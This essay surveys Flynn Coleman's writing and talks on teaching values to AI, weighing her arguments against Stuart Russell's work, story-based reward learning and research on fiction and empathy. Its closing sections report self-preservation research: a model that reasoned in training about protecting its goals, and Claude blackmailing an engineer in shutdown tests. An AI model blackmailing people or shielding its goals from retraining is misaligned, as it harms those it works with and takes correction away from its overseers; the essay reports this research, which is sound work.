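# Flynn Coleman's talks, interviews and essays on AI ethics and human values

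## Coleman's route to AI and the public record

Flynn Coleman is an international human rights lawyer and writer from Los Angeles. Her first book, *A Human Algorithm: How Artificial Intelligence Is Redefining Who We Are*, came out on 1 October 2019, according to Outspoken Agency's *Flynn Coleman Explores AI Ethics in Debut Book* (2019). In it she argues that people should build human values into artificial intelligence (AI) while designing it. She has made the same case, usually one part at a time, in newspaper essays, podcasts, bookshop events and lectures.

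Before turning to AI, Coleman worked in the law dealing with mass atrocities. She studied at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, took a law degree at Berkeley and then a master's in law at the London School of Economics. In *Flynn Coleman on a Human Algorithm*, an episode of Getting Smart's education podcast, she said she went to London to study human rights law together with behavioural economics. According to Columbia University's *Dr. Flynn Coleman*, she has worked with the United Nations refugee agency and the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried crimes from the Balkan wars of the 1990s. She has also worked in Rwanda and Cambodia, and in Chile she studied with a member of the country's truth and reconciliation commission. She told the podcast she was drawn to these places by the question of how people come together again after a society has torn itself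 apart.

Coleman's fellowships came later, and most of them combine law and technology. Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, part of the Kennedy School, gave her a fellowship in technology and human rights, and she became a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project. She was already a Harvard fellow in August 2020 and held both posts in April 2022. She then moved to Europe, where she held senior fellowships at the European University Institute in Florence and the University of Milan. Information Society Law Center's *Flynn Coleman* dates the Milan fellowship to 2023–2025. Columbia University's *Flynn Coleman, DIA* lists her current posts as lecturer in negotiation and conflict resolution and visiting scholar in a programme on women, peace and leadership.

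### The satellite images

Tom Vander Ark, who interviewed Coleman for the Getting Smart episode, asked her when she first became aware of AI. She described joining, years earlier, one of the first teams to try satellite imagery for humanitarian work, at an organisation she called the Genocide Prevention Center. The team had to negotiate with the Russians for access to the satellites, and then it needed a cloudless day. Once it had both, it could see mass graves from above. The team had achieved its aim, but Coleman recalled thinking that "everyone was already dead and gone."

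Coleman had done a lot of work documenting atrocities and still thought it important, but it came too late to save anyone, and she wanted measures that would protect people beforehand. That led her to think about technology and human rights in general, which she said "now has to mean artificial intelligence" because AI will be so central to whatever technology comes next.

Coleman told the story again in a lecture at the Chautauqua Institution, a summer lecture and arts centre in New York State. The Chautauquan Daily's *Author, international human rights attorney Flynn Coleman discusses making AI more empathetic* (2020) dates the satellite work to 2001. If that date is right, the book came some eighteen years after the images, so a sudden conversion is unlikely. Coleman called the episode only "one of the touch points."

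The satellite story also doesn't fully explain the kind of prevention Coleman describes in the interview, which concerns the machines themselves: who builds them, whom they serve and what values go into them. That is a reasonable concern, but it doesn't strictly follow from the story. Someone who has watched evidence arrive too late might be expected to want it sooner, perhaps from software that detects preparations for a massacre.

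She also continued her earlier work. In *Bearing Witness in the Digital Age*, Coleman (2022) urged investigators of Russia's invasion of Ukraine to collect and verify digital evidence immediately. She warned that photographs and videos would not be enough without proof of intent, such as soldiers' phones and messages from their superiors. The same month, she told TIME that survivors and families have a right to a record whether or not a court convicts anyone, "because memories fade."

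### The book and its terms

According to Counterpoint Press' summary of *A Human Algorithm*, machines are about to end the era of human intellectual superiority, and people need to plan for it. The machines could improve health, relieve poverty and help explain consciousness, but they could also do great harm, so it is critical to instil values, ethics and morals in them. Coleman gives equal weight to laws, policies and oversight, which is easy to miss in the shorter interviews. The longer summary accompanying LBI Show's *Interview with Flynn Coleman* adds that a diverse group of people should take part in the design, so that human rights, empathy and equity become core principles of the technology. She also told Getting Smart that people who try to put empathy into a machine may become better people in the process, which she sees as another reason to try.

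Coleman spent about two years writing the book, and research from the first year was often out of date by the second. She calls the book hopeful and thinks the future will probably fall in a "messy, hopeful, optimistic middle place" between the best and worst predictions. Reviewers mostly read the book as hopeful too. Penguin Random House reprints only favorable reviews, and the most useful is from Kirkus Reviews, which praised the book's energy and also observed that Coleman "necessarily operates in the realm of conjecture."

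Narrow AI is a system built for particular tasks, such as recommending films or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Coleman also calls "strong AI," is a machine that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. Value alignment, or alignment, means getting an AI system to pursue aims that fit human values.

Coleman moves freely between narrow AI and AGI. Her claim that human intellectual superiority is ending concerns something like AGI. When Vander Ark asked whether discrimination, autonomous weapons or surveillance should worry people most, she said all of them, and insisted that the misuse was already happening. Those are mainly harms from narrow systems, and even excellent evidence of them may be of little use in working out how to give values to a machine with general intelligence.

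### Essays and interviews

Coleman's essays are the best guide to her views because she chose the wording herself. Three appeared in 2019: one in The Next Web on why rules are not enough, one in Literary Hub on what machines might learn from fiction, and one in the Boston Globe on non-human minds. In *The Age of Atomization*, published in Tech Policy Press on 5 May 2023, Coleman (2023) returned to the subject and asked what digital technology does to social life. All four essays are still available as text. Her website also lists, without dates, several more pieces whose titles suggest they are about AI, including "Beyond killer robots" and "The transcendent promise of intelligent machines."

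Most of the interviews date from 2019 and 2020, when the book was new. Getting Smart provides the fullest written record, a transcript of the whole conversation. The episode is undated, but Coleman and Vander Ark discuss phone apps for tracing virus cases as something new in the last few days, so they must have spoken early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The transcript is uncorrected and calls Coleman, who held a Luce scholarship in Asia, "a loose scholar," so it may not always give her exact words. Seattle24x7's *A Human Algorithm*, also in writing, presents her as a lawyer who has turned from the ways past cultures adopted technology to the question of how people should live with AI.

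The other interviews are recordings, and for several of them the only text is a host's summary or a biography. Coleman spoke to Triangulation and RoboPsych. On Between Worlds she talked about how tools and people evolve together, non-human intelligence and the danger of automating inequality. The Podpage guest page for her appearance on the technology podcast Techmeme Ride Home has a biography but doesn't describe what she said. LBI Show provides the publisher's description instead of a transcript.

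Coleman then appeared on a books podcast hosted by Richard Kilgarriff on 25 July 2020. According to the notes in Audioboom's *Flynn Coleman* (2020), she thinks people should look at AI through a moral lens and from many points of view, and should become partners of robots instead of fighting them for control of the planet. In the undated notes to Stories of Transformation's *Flynn Coleman Wants to Shift The Focus From Distraction to Meaningful Action*, her view is that many of the effects of algorithms on human rights are harmful and that algorithms spread discrimination. She proposes using the same technologies to empower marginalised people and close the digital divide. The Art & Science of Learning's *What is the “I” in AI?* (2022), released on 23 February 2022, is about whether engineers should base AI on a narrow idea of human intelligence.

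Such notes are good evidence of a conversation's topics but poor evidence of how Coleman argued, because somebody else wrote them, often to attract listeners.

### Talks

Coleman has spoken in public far more often than she has published. Her *selected talks by flynn* has more than fifty entries, from the New York Stock Exchange to a library in Michigan, but only three include a year. Other dates come from her speaking agency, Outspoken Agency; her *U.S. book tour for a human algorithm*; and notices from the hosts Calvin University (*Flynn Coleman*), DES (*Flynn Coleman*, 2022) and Columbia University (*NECR Webinar*, 2024).

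| Date | Event | Subject or main claim | Available record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Plywood Presents, Atlanta Symphony Hall | Asks whether people can teach AI social and moral good | Summary from Outspoken Agency |
| 30 September to 4 November 2019 | Eight book events, from Los Angeles to Brooklyn | *A Human Algorithm* | Listings |
| 14 August 2020 | Chautauqua Institution, online | More empathetic AI; the value of non-human intelligence | Report in The Chautauquan Daily |
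| 12 January 2021 | January Series, Calvin University | "The Future of AI" | Title and date; no recording found |
| 2021 | MTL Connect, Montreal, closing keynote | Not stated | Entry in Coleman's list |
| 2022 | DN Unlimited, Berlin | "A Human Algorithm" | Title only |
| 2022 or 2023 | DES, Madrid | Not stated | Profile from DES, March 2022; Coleman's list has 2023 |
| 18 April 2024 | Columbia University, online | AI, human rights and democracy | Announcement from Columbia University |

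The Atlanta talk matters most for the chronology. Two years before the book, Coleman was already asking its central question.

On her book tour, Coleman appeared with the philosopher Susan Schneider in Washington on 2 October 2019 and with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Portland on 15 October. Princeton University Press describes Schneider's work as examining whether robots can really be conscious. Schneider or Mitchell might well have challenged Coleman's answer by asking whether a machine can hold a value at all, but the listings don't record what anyone said.

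Coleman lists four TEDx talks: "How Social Enterprise Is Social Activism" at TEDxUNC, "Human Rights and Technology: Through the Looking Glass" at an unnamed TEDx event, and untitled appearances at TEDx Napa Valley and TEDxLSE. Her biographies, however, describe her as a three-time TEDx speaker. The "Looking Glass" and Napa Valley talks may be the same one, which would explain the difference, but this is unconfirmed. No date, recording or transcript has been found for any of the talks, so their main claims are unknown beyond the two titles.

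Coleman's broadcast appearances have left about as little record. Her undated press list includes BBC World News, the BBC technology programme Digital Planet, and the television stations KING 5 in Seattle and KATU in Portland. The book tour stopped in both cities, so the interviews with the two local stations probably date from October 2019.

Of Coleman's lectures, the one at Chautauqua has the best public account. She gave it online, as the last in a week of talks titled "The Science of Us." She complained that people treat the human brain as the "gold standard" of intelligence, although nobody fully understands it and there is no generally agreed definition of human intelligence. She opened with an octopus, and suggested that engineers might do better to look at other species too. She also argued that technology mirrors its designers, so a fair system needs a diverse group of them. She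 said experts are often the worst forecasters because they stay inside their own fields and have a stake in being right, while beginners can see what specialists miss. The newspaper reports no evidence for this claim about forecasting, and it needs some. Coleman's case for inclusion would be safer if she argued that people affected by a technology can have a right to a say in it, whether or not they forecast better than experts.

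Coleman had made the argument from rights a few days earlier in The Chautauquan Daily's preview of the lecture, *International human rights attorney Flynn Coleman to alleviate AI, technology fears* (2020). She said that everyone should have a voice in the future of technology "because it affects everyone," and that it was dangerous to build that future without a democratic process. After the lecture, the moderator, Emily Morris, asked what an ordinary person could do. Coleman wanted more inclusion at "every echelon of leadership," including school boards and local government, and small daily acts of care for other people.

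According to the Chautauqua report, Coleman told her audience there that AI and computerisation would be the biggest disruptors in the history of labour economies. Outspoken Agency uses almost the same sentence in two of its standard descriptions of her talks. She evidently reuses her material, as most lecturers do, so her undocumented talks on work and technology probably made many of the same points.

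The latest dated item is the Columbia webinar of 18 April 2024. Columbia announced it as a conversation on AI, human rights and democracy, and the event's title still named Coleman's 2019 book. No dated essay, interview or talk was found from the rest of 2024, 2025 or 2026.

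## Why Coleman says rules are not enough

Coleman made her fullest case for teaching values to machines in The Next Web's *We can’t just regulate — we must teach our AIs values* (2019), which appeared on 19 November, seven weeks after the book. She isn't against regulation. She writes of her "immense respect" for the historic human rights documents and agrees with many of the current efforts to bring human rights into the design of AI. Her complaint is that standards alone won't protect people from what is coming. The essay moves quickly, so it helps to write the argument out:

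1. Human rights law is a great achievement, but governments enforce it poorly.
2. The people who drafted it did not foresee machines that would do people's thinking for them.
3. Political leaders may find it easier to agree on values for machines than to enforce limits on the companies that build them.
4. Machines that look after people will treat them better if the machines hold values.
5. So people must try to give machines values, although nobody yet knows whether they can.

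### What the law lacks

Coleman's example of poor enforcement is the United States after the abolition of slavery, when Southern states imposed segregation through the Jim Crow laws. It's a good example of people winning a right and then losing it. The Constitution promised everyone equal protection from 1868, but for most of a century that did little for Black Americans. Still, the example doesn't favour values over rules as clearly as Coleman needs it to. Jim Crow was itself law, and the problem was the values of the people who wrote it. Ending it took new statutes and federal enforcement as well as a change in attitudes. Rules do fail when nobody is willing to apply them, but that is as much a reason to enforce them better as to look for something else.

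The age of the post-war human rights documents isn't much of an objection to them if their terms are general enough to cover new technology. Their drafters weren't thinking about software, but a ban on discrimination can cover a decision whether a clerk or a program makes it. Coleman relies on this flexibility herself. In The Thirlby's *The Transcendent Promise of Intelligent Machines* (2019), an extract from the book, she proposes a legal right to "cognitive liberty," meaning the freedom to control one's own mental state, and adds that some founding human rights instruments arguably anticipated it.

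### Values and rules

Coleman told Seattle24x7 that "rules can be broken or followed for the wrong reason." She said that people who act on their values instead look for what underlies a rule and follow it only when it agrees with those values.

She gave no example, but a care robot can illustrate her point. Suppose a nursing home gives its robot the rule that Mr Hughes gets his blood pressure tablet at eight every morning. One morning he is pale and dizzy, and he has just fainted. Low blood pressure can cause these symptoms, and the tablet may lower it further. The robot still gives him the tablet at eight, following the rule even though the rule was meant to keep him well. A robot that valued his health would have withheld the tablet.

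A robot with that much discretion might hold back a tablet Mr Hughes needs because it has mistaken tiredness for illness. The rule was crude, but a nurse could quickly check whether the robot had followed it. It is much harder to check whether the robot has understood what is good for him. The home could write a better rule, such as "if the patient seems unwell, wait and call the nurse," which would deal with this case but probably miss the next one. Coleman is right that no list of rules covers everything, but she was describing how people should treat rules. A machine given the same freedom could decide when to follow its instructions.

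In the Next Web essay, Coleman defends the claim about caring machines by asking whether an empathetic machine would neglect the sick, and whether an algorithm with a moral code would value money over people. It's hard to answer anything but no, because each question describes a machine that already has the virtue at issue. Coleman still needs to show that engineers can build such a machine. The answer is also a little too simple, since a kind nurse with twelve patients will neglect somebody, and a hospital that ignores its finances will soon be unable to pay its nurses.

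### Agreeing on values

The weakest part of the argument is the claim about politics. Coleman says that politicians on opposite sides mostly "profess to cherish" similar values. She thinks it may be more productive for them to agree on which values to build into technology than to police its makers, and that better policies will follow once they do. She cites climate change as an example of how badly regulation usually works, since years of scientific warnings have produced only modest legislation.

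Climate change is a poor example for her purpose. Almost all politicians have said for decades that future generations matter, but the policies have not followed because they would cost particular people money. The same could easily happen with AI. Coleman describes Russia, China and the United States as racing to build machines far smarter than people. A company in that race has the same reasons to neglect values as to resist inspection, so it would take an enforced rule to make it comply.

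People who agree on a word like "compassion" may also disagree once they have a case to decide. In Thrive Global's *We Should Embrace Artificial Intelligence*, another extract from the book, Coleman welcomes an experiment called the Technological Incarceration Project, which would use sensors and machine learning to hold offenders at home instead of in prison. She considers this more humane. Somebody equally committed to compassion could object that it turns a family's home into a cell and puts everyone in it under watch, and Coleman elsewhere counts excessive surveillance among the dangers already here. The designers would still have to decide what the sensors record. A list of values vague enough for everyone to sign won't settle that question, and the leaders will argue about a list precise enough to settle it as they would about a statute.

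The Thrive Global extract opens with a much easier case, in which an AI system warns Los Angeles eleven minutes before an earthquake and everyone gets out in time. Everyone wants to survive an earthquake, so the designers can do much of their work without asking whose values to use. Coleman then describes machines that help run institutions fairly and so help people past their "tribal and partisan divides." This is circular, because people would need to get past many of those divides to agree on what fairness the machines should apply.

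Coleman acknowledges the difficulty in the Next Web essay, where she asks, "whose conscience should it be?", and says that terms such as "values" and "ethics" are hard to pin down because people's choices depend on culture, emotion and experience. She doesn't answer the question before moving on to the need for global principles. In the Thrive Global extract, she warns that there is no reason to expect AI to want what people want, and concludes that people must first identify their own goals and priorities. That is sensible advice, but it still leaves open whose goals and priorities should count.

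Coleman comes closest to an answer in "AI: are we building a partner, or a Frankenstein's monster?", published in The Irish Times. She estimates that only 10,000 people in the world have the education to build AI, and wants anthropologists, sociologists, activists and human rights advocates to join them, along with people of different ages, abilities, faiths and incomes. She suggests that Frankenstein might have done better if he had consulted his colleagues and friends. She thinks AI's builders should be guided by "moral imagination," by which she means a curiosity about what is good and a readiness to solve problems creatively and fairly, without groupthink.

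A wider group will notice harms that a narrow one misses, which is reason enough to include more people. But it will also contain more disagreement, and Coleman doesn't say how its members should decide when they still differ after hearing one another out. She doesn't say whether they should vote, or whether some rights should be beyond the reach of a majority. Constitutions and human rights treaties exist partly to answer such questions, so she could have drawn more on her own field here.

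In the Thirlby extract, Coleman also imagines "personal, devoted AIs" that show people how marketers exploit their data. This adds a complication, because a machine devoted to one person would help its owner cheat a neighbour if asked, while a machine with universal values would refuse. Coleman wants both loyalty and fairness, as most people would, but she doesn't rank them.

These three extracts all come from the book, so they are not later developments of Coleman's view, although her website lists them beside the Next Web essay as separate pieces. The Thirlby published its extract on 11 November 2019, and the Thrive Global page is undated. The Irish Times extract probably appeared about a year after the others, because the newspaper describes the book as "out now" from Melville House UK, whose edition the distributor Turnaround dates to 15 October 2020. The points this extract adds about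 moral imagination were already part of her 2019 argument.

### Treaties, government and schools

Coleman also wants new laws. She told Seattle24x7 that climate protocols, constitutional amendments and bans on chemical and nuclear weapons could help people draft rules and treaties for AI, and that they should study where such efforts succeeded and failed. Inspectors can check the tanks at a chemical plant, while a constitutional amendment binds one country and relies on its courts. A trained AI model is a file that people can copy, so inspectors enforcing a ban modelled on the one for chemical weapons would have to check something else, perhaps data centres. Coleman doesn't go into this, and her remark is best read as a suggestion about where to start.

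The interviewer then asked how she could hope for the political will to regulate AI, given how little members of Congress and Facebook had understood each other at the 2018 hearings. She answered that the technology industry needs a wider range of people. That may be true, but a more varied industry doesn't give legislators the will to regulate it.

She was more direct with Getting Smart. Vander Ark suggested that the world needed more "nimble" government that could reach agreements quickly while protecting privacy and health. Coleman agreed and said the seventh chapter of her book contains specific proposals. She mentioned changing the quarterly reporting that ties companies to short-term profit, and "innovating our democracy," which she did not explain. She blamed the two-party system for deadlock and said the system works as its designers intended, for some people and not for others, and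 is not broken. She also wanted animals and ecosystems to be recognized as deserving rights and dignity.

Earlier in the conversation, after talking about leaders who put values first, she said that "none of this is possible" with the present economic and political systems. This is hard to reconcile with the Next Web essay, where values are attractive because people might agree on them even though existing political systems are bad at enforcing limits. If values and limits both need political reform first, teaching values is not a way around the failings of those systems. A reviewer for the New York Journal of Books raised the related concern that the book is weakest on how to achieve its vision, and that it isn't clear whether the people who now hold undue power share it.

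Vander Ark described a Pittsburgh-area district working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to teach AI ethics to all its middle-school pupils. Coleman called such teaching "essential" and wanted much more of it, starting when children are very young. She would combine philosophy and human rights with computer science, so that even pupils who will never write code expect a say in how the technology works. This is one of her more practical ideas, and it would be worth doing even if machines could never hold values. But it is slow, since a twelve-year-old who took such a class in 2020 was only eighteen in 2026, and Coleman insists in her essay that people have very little time to adjust.

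### The duty to try, and Stuart Russell's alternative

Coleman ends the Next Web essay by admitting that nobody knows whether people can instil values in machines. She still sees a "moral imperative to give it a shot", and says that failing to try is also an ethical choice. She compares the effort to building seaworthy ships, breaking the Enigma code and reaching the moon, which people didn't know they could do until they tried.

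That is a fair argument for doing the research, but it doesn't show that anyone should rely on the result. The comparisons obscure this difference because they are all successes, and in each case failure would have been obvious. A bad ship sinks, and a wrong guess at an Enigma setting produces gibberish, but a machine with the wrong values might behave very well for as long as its makers were testing it.

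Seattle24x7's interviewer cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in support of Coleman, writing that Russell believes the survival of the species may depend on instilling values in AI. The interviewer gives no source, but there is some basis for the claim. In *Why robots must share our values*, a short video for the World Economic Forum, Russell (2015) called it vital that people and machines share a set of values. By 2019, however, he was warning readers against this way of putting it. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, which Nathan Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that "putting in values" is "exactly the mistake" to avoid, because getting them right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic.

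Part of the confusion is over the word "value", which in economics and AI research means roughly how much somebody wants something, however trivial or grand. Russell now favors the word "preferences". *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Quanta Magazine, 2020) sets out the three principles of his proposal. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them chiefly from what people do. One way of learning preferences from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine is given a reward signal, a score that it learns to increase, while in the inverse method it watches a person and works out what score that person seems to be pursuing.

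The uncertainty is there for safety, and Russell and his collaborators showed why with a small model called the off-switch game. Robbie, a robot, can book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. It estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. With only those two options, Robbie should book. But it can also ask Harriet and let her switch it off. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants the room, which is then worth +30 on average, and a 40 per cent chance that she doesn't and stops Robbie, which gives 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, compared with 10 for booking without asking. The researchers proved that in general a robot like Robbie will prefer to let Harriet decide unless it is completely certain what she would do.

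In the nursing home, a robot of this kind would call the nurse instead of handing over the tablet at eight regardless or deciding on its own to withhold it. Coleman describes a similar arrangement in the Thirlby extract, where an algorithm uses audience data to work out how a television script should go and the screenwriter is free to do the opposite.

Russell's approach has its own difficulties. In the hotel example, asking Harriet helps only because she prevents bad bookings, so it helps less if she is a poor judge of what is good for her. Russell concedes that people often act irrationally and change their minds, which makes it hard to infer their preferences from their behaviour.

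Russell doesn't fully avoid Coleman's question about conscience either. He suggests that machines could learn a separate model of preferences for each of the billions of people on Earth, so no one would have to choose a single set of values. But people's preferences conflict, and Russell illustrates how a machine might handle this by having it add up everyone's utilities and choose the option with the largest total. Many philosophers reject that as a moral rule. He also says that one person's right to life always outweighs another's religious reason for killing them, and he expects programmers to be able to give harmful preferences less weight. These positions are reasonable, but somebody still has to build them into the machine. His advantage over Coleman is that a machine that stays unsure about what people want can let them correct a mistake.

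### Values in practice

The companies that make today's AI models wrote the models' values themselves, without an assembly of world leaders. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, ranks the company's instructions above those of businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions above ordinary users'. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is closer to Coleman's view, because the company generally prefers cultivating judgement and good values to imposing strict rules, though it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make biological weapons. One of its reasons would also fit the nursing home example. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about helping them.

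Coleman was right that developers would come to see rules as insufficient, but less right about the politics. The companies did not wait for a global set of principles, and their first answer to "whose conscience?" is their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day limit for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's legislators could pass it without agreeing on what compassion means, because it mainly requires companies to disclose things. It's a modest law in a single state, so it doesn't refute Coleman's doubts about stronger limits. But she had expected agreement on values to come before enforceable rules, and in this case the rule came first.

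It is unclear whether anyone can trust the values that companies train into their models. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other ethical commitments, because the training may have gone wrong without anybody noticing. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, that the Chinese model occasionally reasoned during training, without being prompted, about how its actions there would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted.

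This reasoning could help a machine keep good values under pressure, as Coleman might want, but Apollo warns that it could also preserve bad goals. The finding concerns occasional reasoning in one model, and it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had bad goals or successfully resisted a correction. Still, it does complicate the duty to try. If the nursing home found that its robot had learned a mistaken idea of kindness, the obvious remedy would be to retrain it, but that could fail if the robot behaved so as to protect its values during training.

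## What machines should learn from: stories and other minds

In an essay for Literary Hub, Coleman suggests teaching machines values through literature. The essay is another extract from *A Human Algorithm*. The magazine gives no publication date but credits the 2019 book, so Coleman wrote the essay before anyone could see what today's language models would do with the books they are trained on.

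Coleman reasons that fiction lets readers into other people's minds, which makes them more empathetic and improves their theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, feel and intend. A person can read only so many novels in a lifetime, but a machine has no such limit. Machines might therefore learn empathy from great literature, then pass on the courage of Arundhati Roy or the wisdom of Toni Morrison to people whose own empathy is fading.

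It is doubtful that fiction would change machines the way Coleman says it changes people. She explains its effect partly by oxytocin, a hormone that she says the brain produces when a story absorbs us, and machines have no hormones. She also says that the effect takes time, because readers have to live with characters through a long story and can't get the same thing from tweets. Machines have the advantage of reading fast, but if slow immersion is what changes people, a machine that reads ten thousand novels may be doing something quite different.

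Coleman writes that literature "obviously isn't the whole answer" to making AI ethical, and that compassion will take far more than software that can detect sadness in a face.

### How Quixote learns from a story

Coleman's one technical example is Quixote, a system by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech. Their paper, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, starts from the premise that programmers can't list every value a machine would need, so the machine has to learn them. Coleman has a similar worry about rules.

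Georgia Tech's press release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) explains the method. The researchers first collect many short accounts of the same errand from people online. Scheherazade, an earlier system of Riedl's, uses these accounts to work out which events usually happen and in what order, and produces a plot graph, a map of the acceptable ways to complete the errand. Quixote turns the map into a reward signal, so that an agent gains points for acting like the hero of the stories and loses them for straying. The agent then practises by trial and error until it scores well.

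In Georgia Tech's example, somebody sends a robot to collect a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot could wait in line and pay, or grab the medicine and run. Invented numbers show how the stories change its choice. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for bringing the medicine home and loses 1 for every minute it takes. A robbery takes three minutes and scores 7, while queueing and paying takes eight minutes and scores 2, so the robot learns to steal. Now suppose the plot graph adds 3 points each for joining the queue, handing over the prescription and paying. Queueing and paying now scores 11 and the robbery still scores 7, so the robot learns to queue.

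Harrison and Riedl tested the approach in *Towards Learning From Stories*, using a simulation called Pharmacy World. Their agent used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring. It learned what they call "believable" behaviour, which is a more modest achievement than empathy.

In Coleman's terms, Quixote teaches rules. She objects that people can follow a rule for the wrong reason, and this robot waits in line because doing so earns it points. If the pharmacist collapsed behind the counter, the robot would probably keep waiting its turn, unless someone had written a story in which that happened.

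Riedl told Science Friday that he was giving Quixote "very simple stories" that were more like procedures, such as how to catch a plane or pick up groceries. Quixote hadn't been given any great literature either, although a reader of Coleman's essay could easily think it had, since she introduces it soon after Virginia Woolf and Anne Frank.

Novels would be much harder to use. Coleman wants people and machines to learn from characters such as Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, who goes to prison for stealing a loaf of bread to feed his sister's children. A robot rewarded for acting like Valjean might well steal. Human readers already bring a good deal of moral judgement to the book, so they don't usually conclude that they should steal.

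Riedl called Quixote "a primitive first step" towards moral reasoning, best suited to robots with a limited purpose. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) adds that stories may leave out the detail a machine needs for something as complicated as driving. Riedl's group developed the idea further in *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), in which an agent builds a picture of the world in a single example story and rewards itself for making its own surroundings match. They tested this in text-based games, which are very different from real settings such as a hospital ward.

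### What fiction does to people

Coleman writes that science has "proven" that literary fiction increases empathy, which was too strong a claim even in 2019. Her main source is a 2013 paper by the psychologists David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano. In five experiments, they had people read literary fiction, popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing, and then tested their theory of mind. In the best-known test, people look at 36 photographs of strangers' eyes and choose the word that fits each expression. The readers of literary fiction did better. Coleman cites the paper as evidence for "long-form" fiction, but the participants read only short stories and extracts, so it can't show that the effect depends on long immersion.

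Other researchers have struggled to repeat the result. In *Is reading fiction associated with a higher mind-reading ability?*, a Japanese team had people read fiction for 30 minutes and found no improvement on the eyes test. The team cites several other failures, and one success by researchers who used the same criteria as Kidd and Castano to exclude participants. It also found that when about 400 people took both halves of the test, the correlation between their two scores was only 0.30, which is low for halves that should measure the same ability. An unreliable test could have hidden a real effect in the Japanese study, but it also makes the original finding harder to trust.

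Pooling the studies gives a more favourable picture. *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* combines eight studies of theory of mind and similar skills and finds an average gain of 0.27 standard deviations. If that figure is right, a typical reader would outscore about 61 per cent of people who hadn't done the reading, compared with 50 per cent if reading made no difference. But the results vary widely, not all the studies test literary fiction, and the later ones, which were planned and registered in advance, tended to find smaller gains. Fiction probably helps a little, at least with some kinds of reading and some readers.

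Longer programmes may do more. *Reading about minds* describes a study in German after-school centres, where children aged seven to nine read together in eight 90-minute sessions. They got better at identifying and naming feelings, including feelings a character was hiding. This programme is closer to the patient reading Coleman has in mind, although reading in a group may have helped as much as the books.

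"Empathy" covers several different abilities here. Someone who picks the word "jealous" for a pair of eyes has recognised a feeling. The German children also learned to describe feelings. Caring about feelings, which is what Coleman most wants from machines, is a separate ability, since a swindler can recognise and describe feelings very well without caring about them. The pooled analysis found a smaller average gain for caring and kind behaviour, 0.19 across six studies.

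She also argues that people are losing their empathy, "due in large part to their digital lifestyles." Her source is a 2011 analysis by Sara Konrath and two colleagues, who combined 72 samples of American students from 1979 to 2009. The later students rated themselves less concerned about others and less inclined to see things from another person's point of view. The analysis can't show that computers were the cause, because much else changed in those thirty years. Konrath and other colleagues later extended the data to 2018 and found that both ratings had been rising since about 2008, just as smartphones were spreading. Coleman could not have known this when she wrote the book, but it badly weakens her claim that digital life was reducing students' empathy.

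### After the machines had read the novels

Coleman was right that machines would soon read more fiction than any person could. Meta trained its models on Books3, a collection of pirated books with some 183,000 titles, including over 60,000 novels, according to *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026). Someone reading a novel a week would need more than 1,100 years to finish them. They include work by Nobel laureates, self-published erotica and Dungeons & Dragons tie-ins.

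Companies wanted these books because they made the models more capable, not for their moral lessons, and Elkins suspects that the companies don't really know why the books helped. Riedl might not have minded the mixture, since he told Science Friday that selecting stories by hand could accidentally reinforce some behaviours. Elkins worries that a machine that mastered the emotional patterns of fiction could manipulate people on a large scale. Such a machine would be very good at recognising and describing feelings but might not care about them.

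Some of this reading seems to have done harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. When Claude was tested, it sometimes blackmailed him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that Claude treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, which it had most likely learned from science fiction. Coleman recommends science fiction to people because it helps them think about the future, but the genre looks riskier for a machine that may take the robot's part as its own.

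Kutasov and colleagues then used AI to write about 12,000 better stories, in which an AI behaves well and the narration explains its reasons and state of mind. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many were about difficult conversations with users. Adding them to the other training documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

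This is the best evidence so far for Coleman's idea. But a machine wrote the stories to fit a company's own principles, so they are very different from Toni Morrison's work, and a model that blackmails someone in almost a fifth of tests is not safe. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have done as well.

Another of their results supports Coleman's preference for values over rules. When they trained a model on thousands of examples of an AI refusing to misbehave, misconduct fell only from 22 per cent to 15. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent. The second set of examples taught the reasons as well as the conduct, which is close to what Coleman means by a value.

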